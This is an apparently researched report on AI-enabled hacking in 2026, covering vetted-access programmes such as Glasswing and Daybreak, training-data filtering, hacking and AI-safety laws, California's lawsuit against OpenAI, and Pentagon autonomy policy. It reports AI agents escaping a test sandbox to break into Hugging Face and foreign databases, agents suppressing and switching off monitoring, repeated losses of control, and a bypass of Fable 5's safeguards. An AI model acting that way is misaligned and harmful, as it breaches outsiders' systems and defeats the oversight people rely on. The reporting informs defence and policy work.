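When investigators are sure enough, they close the accounts. The effect depends on what the users needed the model for. The ShinyHunters affiliates had agents doing the work during each intrusion, so losing access would stop an operation halfway, at least until they found another key. The missile cell in Yemen, the Chinese researcher with the targeting suite and the consultant in Mali had already built software that could run without Claude, so a ban after three months may achieve almost nothing against software projects.

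As a last layer of defense, developers can tell others about the misuse they find. Anthropic says that it passed intelligence from its September cases to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the company to judge when sharing is appropriate. Sharing can stop a banned user from moving to a competitor, and it lets possible victims search their own systems for traces.

Contracts can also restrict the sharing of information about software flaws. Partners in Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos at first had to keep what they learned about such flaws inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed the terms in May 2026 so that partners could share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, as long as they followed the usual rules of responsible disclosure.

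### Project Glasswing

Companies let their most capable hacking models do nearly everything a security professional might ask, but they restrict who can use them. Their usual approach is to make a model widely available and restrict what it will do.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation,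 and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

The purpose of restricting the release was to give the people who write and maintain software time to fix it before attackers had a comparable model. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, so a restricted release may give them roughly that long.

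According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company began adding about 150 organisations to the programme in June, by which time the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. A Reuters report, published by Claims Journal as *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), gives a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

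In October Anthropic (2026) admitted that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The likely reason is that few of the reported flaws had a fix, only about one in 23 by VulnCheck's count. The company has since started offering free scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to help the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

### Who gets in now

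On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a parallel scheme that had let vetted security teams use its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions. The merged scheme has three tiers, and existing Glasswing members move to the least restricted one.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of systems like power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
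| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer | None |

An individual applicant has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and describes its security work. For the Red Team tier, Anthropic also asks for background checks on users, devices that the organisation controls and evidence that the team does red teaming. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Anthropic reviews each application for the top tier together with the US government. Since Glasswing's members came from more than fifteen countries, this gives the US government a say in which foreign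 organisations may use the model with the fewest restrictions.

The newest version, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. On 30 November, Anthropic extended Mythos access to verified security teams in the US public sector through Amazon's government cloud (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

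OpenAI has taken a similar approach, but with more emphasis on wide access. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company was shifting from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them, and that it planned to admit thousands of individuals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access in May. Approved defenders got fewer refusals from the standard model, but filters still blocked password theft and attacks on other people's systems. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, got the more permissive GPT‑5.5‑Cyber.

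Since August the programme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers for approved people and organisations. Daybreak Blue removes the outside filters from OpenAI's general models and is meant for most defensive work. Daybreak Red gives access to the models trained for hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol still completes only 2.0% of advanced requests for a Blue user, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95.0% for a Red user.

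The latest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that it produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI gave it first to selected Red customers and promised it to the rest over the following weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) notes that OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical" on its own risk scale, up from "High" for the previous version, and that all the performance figures come from OpenAI. Since its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company also has to worry about what such a model does when its user is honest. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set.

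Shao reports that Google's own programme, Fairwind, lets vetted defenders use Gemini 4 Argon without the usual restrictions on hacking.

### Does restricting access work?

None of the hacking or weapons cases in Anthropic's September report involved a Mythos or Fable model, which is the most encouraging evidence for these safeguards. The only misuse of those models that Anthropic found was one case of distillation, in which someone used a model's answers to train another model. All the remaining cases involved Anthropic's other models, which had weaker safeguards.

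That is encouraging, but the comparison isn't fair. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Almost no one had access to Mythos early in that period, and at most a few hundred organisations had it later, while attackers could buy or steal access to Opus and Sonnet throughout. Restricting access probably kept criminals away from Mythos. The record provides less evidence on whether Fable's safeguards would hold for a year against people trying hard to break them.

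Much now depends on those safeguards. Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off on a hacking test whose results Anthropic has published. Mythos 5.1, which the company gave only to vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. So in at least one respect, the general public already has access to a more capable model than one Anthropic had been withholding. The protection against misuse is now a set of filters, which is much easier to get around than the protection in April, when most people didn't have the model at all.

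### Stolen logins and honest-looking applicants

A vetted account is also more useful to a thief than an ordinary one, because its model is trained to refuse fewer requests. The companies have responded with stricter login rules. OpenAI has required hardware security keys, small physical devices that confirm a login, for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. Anthropic's vetted customers must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December even the lowest tier may not use long-lived keys. Under the seven-day rule, the stolen key that ShinyHunters affiliates used for about three weeks would have expired within one week, although they might still have done plenty of damage in that time.

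Resale creates a similar problem, because when a company sells a product built on a model, the model's developer sees that company's account and not the person typing. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval before a vetted firm can use its access to serve customers. It allows services in which the firm's own staff operate the model and check the results, and certain defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. These conditions apply only to vetted access, so a company can still use an ordinary account to run a product for its customers.

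Vetting may also let the wrong person in. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies they had broken into. If that is true, this person had a record as a "bug bounty hunter", one of the groups that can apply for the Defense tier as individuals. ID checks and records of past work are evidence of a person's identity and skills, but not of what they will do next. This is a good reason to reserve the most dangerous uses for organisations, which have more to lose and can supervise their staff, and to keep monitoring people after approval.

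### Models beyond their makers' reach

Most of these layers disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the model then runs on other people's machines. The model may still refuse some requests, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in the test by UK AISI and CAISI. Agent frameworks built for hacking are also free to download, and Anthropic says they reproduce much of what the GTG-1002 group had to build for itself. An attacker who uses one of these frameworks with an open-weight model doesn't depend on any AI company.

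The developer can still control how it trains the model before release. In October 2026, Moonshot tried removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

The new model fails 19% of the test, about twice the 9.5% it would have failed without the change, but it still scores nearly two and a half times as high as its predecessor. The change prevented about a sixth of the improvement, or 9.5 of the 57.5 points the model would have gained. This suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from its general skill at programming and reasoning, which a developer can't remove without making the product much less useful. However, one test isn't enough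 to establish that, and removing more material might have had a larger effect.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised the company's account of the reduction as unusually frank for a product launch, but pointed out that nobody else could check the figures until the company published the weights. The company published them on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Outsiders can now test the model themselves, but they can also train it further, so the reduction may not last in every copy.

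AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to growing fear of AI-driven attacks. The change also makes the model less useful to defenders, some of whom, like Hugging Face with GLM-5.2, use open-weight models partly because closed ones refuse their requests. It affects only Moonshot's model, and a competitor that leaves the material in may have a stronger product for programmers and security teams as well as criminals.

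## Which laws apply to AI systems that can hack?

Many of companies' safeguards are voluntary. The law deals with AI-run hacking partly by punishing people who break into computers and, more recently, by placing duties on companies that build the most capable models. The PaperCut campaign of August 2026 is a fair test of these laws because it was relatively ordinary. Someone used AI agents to exploit flaws that were already public, and the agents breached 395 organisations.

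### Punishing the intruder

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fairly clearly covers the PaperCut attacker, who meant the agents to enter other people's computers. It makes little difference that software did most of the work. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. But the attack was already a crime, and that did not stop the attacker. Tougher enforcement helps only if investigators can identify and arrest the person, who probably speaks Russian and may live out of reach of US police.

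The law is much less suited to break-ins that nobody ordered, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly did the same would be committing a crime, but that the question is harder when an agent does it. An agent can't be prosecuted, and the people who started it may not have intended a break-in.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) look for a way round this problem. They note that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. But one part of the Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. A prosecutor could argue that it is reckless to give a capable model hacking tasks, switch off its safeguards and leave it some internet access.

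The weak point is that the access must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. OpenAI intended its agents to attack practice targets. Cohen and colleagues cite the 1991 case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris wrote the program to enter other people's machines, so the case is only a partial precedent for a company whose agents escaped from a test.

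British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend unauthorised access. The law firm asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real harm should be an offence. Such an offence would give companies a stronger reason to check that a test is really offline, though lawmakers would have to decide how much checking is enough.

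Victims can also sue for damages. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, they would probably have to show that the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, which becomes easier as such incidents become more common. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, who approved it, and what containment they relied on. If companies do this to protect themselves in court, investigators will also have better records after the next incident.

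### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face breach. The suit relies on two broad state laws, neither of which requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted a break-in. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community, and lawyers have traditionally used it against harms like water pollution.

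California argues in its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while breaking its own internal policies. The state says OpenAI and third parties have since identified similar attacks by the company's agents, including on foreign government databases that hold health information.

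California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The total doesn't show how serious the incidents were. An agent that fetched a forbidden file, for example, would be a much smaller problem than one that hacked a hospital. The state blames OpenAI for this uncertainty, saying the company answered its subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages.

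OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His reply is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into outsiders' systems. But if every laboratory knows about the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the breach. The warnings that OpenAI's staff received in May and June also weaken that argument.

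The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works, repay money or property it obtained improperly, and surrender profits from the alleged practices. It also wants penalties, which *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each customer the company misled. The order to change its practices probably matters more than the penalties, because it could cover every future test.

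The case has barely begun, and no court has yet tested the claims. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 22 November he repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

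A victory for California might prevent another breach like the one at Hugging Face, but it would not prevent an attack like PaperCut, where the person in control wants the break-in.

### Europe's duties on developers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to look for dangerous abilities before anyone uses them to cause harm. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

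The Act mentions offensive cyber capabilities only in its preamble, as an example of what developers should consider. The details are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign, and Meta refused.

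The code lists "cyber offence" as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A signatory sets out beforehand how much risk it will accept and tests the model thoroughly enough to bring out its full abilities. When it releases the model, it gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the results. The company must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

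Under the Act as adopted, these duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover the unreleased model that ran most of the agents. However, signatories to the code are expected to manage risks throughout a model's life.

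The news might not have become public any sooner even under a five-day deadline. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on 20 July and announced it the next day. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January incident, and a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident gives it no reason to look for one.

The PaperCut campaign would probably have gone ahead under these rules. The code mainly addresses models that enable large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical systems. This attacker only needed agents that could quickly turn published flaws into working exploits, and the Act doesn't forbid a developer from selling a model that can do so. Assessing a model may still lead a company to add filters or watch accounts more closely, as the largest developers already do.

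The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover a hacking agent that an intelligence service builds for its own use. It still covers a model on general sale, even if an army is one of the customers.

### California and New York

California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about "critical safety incidents". It also protects employees who report dangers. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's.

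| | EU AI Act and code | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the strictest duties | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California's |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
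| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforced by | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Start | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The theft of private code and test answers is far below that threshold.

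One item on the list doesn't require any injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during evaluations designed to elicit it doesn't count. Boone reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. That incident looks closer to what legislators had in mind, but a company can still decide that the risk was not catastrophic and not report it.

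Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was strong but the work was not finished. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill and signed this one only after legislators softened it under industry pressure. Mackenzie Arnold of the research institute LawAI argues that voluntary reports have "proven insufficient" and wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and a clearer view of how companies use models internally. The Hugging Face case supports this argument well. A low reporting threshold could overwhelm officials with trivial reports, but a rule covering any unauthorised access to an outsider's computer would be easy to understand and would have covered Anthropic's break-ins too.

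New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter, but that helps little if hardly any incidents trigger it. Neither state's rules would have required a report about PaperCut unless the damage had been enormous and a developer had realised that its model was involved.

### A voluntary system with an off switch

The federal government has no general law of this kind. In a June executive order, Trump instead asked officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a secret test of hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order's terms, nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

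*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) describes how the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market on 12 June. The administration used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

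The government did have a reason to worry, because somebody had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. But the Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, points out that officials relied on verbal evidence and published no expert evaluation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggests that the administration may have been continuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. But it agrees with Anthropic that a government should be able to block unsafe releases.

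OpenAI's next release suggested that the policy went beyond a feud with one company. According to the intelligence firm Stratfor, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of government-vetted organisations, but said this should not become the long-term default. The same day, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of approved users.

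Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October. Whatever the executive order says, a company that has seen the government remove a competitor's product has good reason to ask permission first, even if no rule requires it. The order's promise about licences is also narrower than it sounds, since it limits only what that part of the order authorises and doesn't affect export controls.

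A real licensing law would at least tell companies what they had to prove and let them appeal. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished the framework in early August but did not make it public. It was therefore unclear which models it covers and whether companies may still share them with foreign governments, which matters to bodies like Britain's AISI. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more positive about the order itself, arguing that a government test of dangerous abilities is a sound foundation for a mandatory system.

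None of this would have prevented the known attacks. The hackers in Anthropic's September report used other models. Government vetting didn't prevent the Hugging Face breach. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in that attack about two weeks after OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved users. They were running inside OpenAI's own test, where rules about customers had no effect.

Another part of the order might have done more to limit the PaperCut attack. It creates a clearing house where companies and the government can find flaws, check them and coordinate the distribution of fixes. The PaperCut attacker could study a fix that had been out for four days, so a service that helped schools install such fixes sooner could have protected many of the victims.

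Open-weight models are harder to control. The agent that Unit 42 found choosing its own targets ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate such models.

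### The Paris Call and a UN deadline

National laws are poorly suited to an attack that reaches 48 countries. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to have models tested externally "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

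Shared alerts could be useful even without penalties. If OpenAI had warned other laboratories in May, when its staff first saw agents reaching the internet, Anthropic might have searched its own records and found its January incident months earlier. An alert about the PaperCut attacker's methods could also have helped other companies recognise the same person on their services. But under the declaration, each signatory decides what deserves an alert, and the declaration does not cover Chinese developers of open-weight models.

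Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The proposal places no duties on anyone yet. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, which leaves the negotiations to a successor. States have also argued about autonomous weapons for much longer than a year without agreeing on a treaty.

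A framework for hacking could be most useful if it committed governments to help one another investigate attacks and arrest the people responsible. Russia and China would have to take part, but Western investigators have traced some of the most serious campaigns to groups working for those two states.

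## Who sets the limits on military use of AI in the United States?

Most of those laws and proposals deal with companies and criminals. The main limit on how the US military uses AI in weapons is a policy the Pentagon wrote for itself and can change. In 2026 Anthropic tried to add its own limits by contract, and senators tried to turn the Pentagon's policy into law.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

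The U.S. Department of Defense sets the policy on autonomous weapons in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers weapons that choose their own targets and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

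The officials check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask for new instructions if it can't. They also review its testing plans, its protection against hacking, the risk to people and things that aren't targets, and its legality. Before the weapon reaches troops, tests have to show that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

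The table applies these rules to some invented examples.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only the vehicle its operator chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down a wave of missiles while the crew can stop it | No | Supervised defence against objects is exempt |
| Sentry gun that fires at people while a guard can stop it | Yes | That exemption doesn't cover human targets |
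| Jammer that finds and disrupts radars by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment is exempt |
| Swarm that hunts for any tank of a certain model | Yes | A model of tank is not a specific group of targets |

In cases of urgent military need, any official who carries out the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-highest official, to waive them. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply after a waiver.

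The directive therefore bans no type of autonomous weapon, not even one that attacks people, as long as the weapon is lawful and passes review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reads the policy as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly said so. It mentions no reports that US forces have deployed such a weapon. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are.

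The word "appropriate" is also open to interpretation. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right amount of human judgement depends on the setting. That is reasonable, since a crew shooting down missiles at sea needs more freedom to automate than a unit fighting in a town. But Human Rights Watch objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. It would be hard to prove that a commander had broken such a vague rule.

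Whether a weapon needs senior review can depend on how troops use it. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a specific group of targets. By the time the swarm arrives 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear under the directive whether they are still attacking what the commander selected. The weapon would need senior review only if they are not.

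A similar problem arises when a weapon can do more than its users allow. Just Security reports that drones from the US company Anduril could plausibly count as autonomous, but that operators have made the final decision to attack. The directive partly addresses this by requiring review for any weapon with an autonomous mode, even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode. Commanders also need approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that would have required review.

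### A rewrite due in September

The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that the Pentagon had last updated the directive in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued one, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the rules on military AI may never become public.

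A revision doesn't have to weaken the limits. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version grew from 15 pages to 24 and clarified the review process without adding major new restrictions. The new order, however, tells the armed forces to speed up their use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for rigorous testing and says commanders remain accountable, so the Pentagon could use it to justify either a stricter or a looser directive.

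The memorandum requires an annual review of the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the policy has never had a fixed schedule for revision. The directive hardly addresses AI agents that plan operations, and annual reviews could help the rules keep up with them. The reviews also give the Pentagon a regular opportunity to relax the rules.

CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system. This would be a large change, because the directive now covers weapons but not most of the software that helps officers choose targets. The directive might then apply to a system like Maven even when an ordinary missile carries out the strike.

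Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the 90-day deadline. In a letter of 12 June, he asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what the Pentagon had done to assess the risks of changing the rules so quickly. Gallego warned that weaker reviews could lead to accidental attacks on US or allied troops as well as civilians. After such an accident, a host country might close its bases or airspace to US forces. That would give an enemy a reason to cause one by interfering with a hastily fielded weapon. This argument should appeal even to officers who care mainly about winning, because it presents careful review as a way to protect their own side.

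### What the watchdog found

The directive also requires weapons that use AI to follow ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. One of them, "traceable", calls for data sources and methods that people can audit. Another, "governable", calls for the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on how closely the Pentagon's AI projects follow its own guidelines. Officials told the GAO that weapons and other projects did not always follow them closely, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects the GAO surveyed included weapons designed to see through camouflage and recognise targets.

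The finding is credible because officials had little reason to admit it if it were untrue. It weakens the argument that the Pentagon's internal rules are enough, particularly for target recognition, where a missing record could prevent investigators from finding out why a weapon hit the wrong target. It doesn't show that any of these weapons is dangerous, since failing to follow a guideline closely could mean anything from filing paperwork late to using software without proper testing.

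### "All lawful purposes"

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The exclusion of fully autonomous weapons went further than Directive 3000.09, because such a weapon can be lawful and can pass the Pentagon's review.

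Anthropic's competitors accepted the Pentagon's standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. A company that does so leaves the limits to the law and Pentagon policy. If the Pentagon then relaxes its directive, the military can do more with the company's model without negotiating a new contract. The company can still turn down individual projects, as Google did when it left the drone contest, or limit its part in them, as OpenAI reportedly did. But a decision about one project doesn't restrict how the military uses a model it already has.

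Negotiations with Anthropic collapsed in February 2026. Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. The designation restricted the military's use of Claude and stopped defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to remove Claude from its systems. Anthropic said the government's wider plan to cut all ties with the company could cost it billions of dollars in revenue.

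### Two designations, two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

| 2026 | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic asks for a review |
| Late March | A judge blocks the government's ban while the case continues | – |
| 8 April | – | Three judges refuse to suspend the second designation |
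| August | Judge Rita Lin rules the first designation unlawful | – |
| 25 September | – | The judges uphold the second designation by two votes to one |

In April, the appeals court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, so it sped up the case. But it described that harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The court did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained important technology during a war. In the meantime, Anthropic could keep its contracts with other government agencies but could not sign new ones with the Pentagon.

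Lin saw the dispute as one about punishment and ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* quotes her as writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with the company after designating it, which made little sense if officials feared that Anthropic would sabotage its own software. In May, the government was defending the designation in court while looking for a way to use Mythos against cyber threats.

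Lin's ruling did not affect the second designation. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

The appeals court sided with the Pentagon on 25 September, in what appears to be the latest ruling. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work it considered authorised under the contract (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the words "ample support" to describe the court's backing for the label. Judge Karen LeCraft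 Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had seen no evidence of malice by Anthropic and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach". The court delayed the effect of its decision, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

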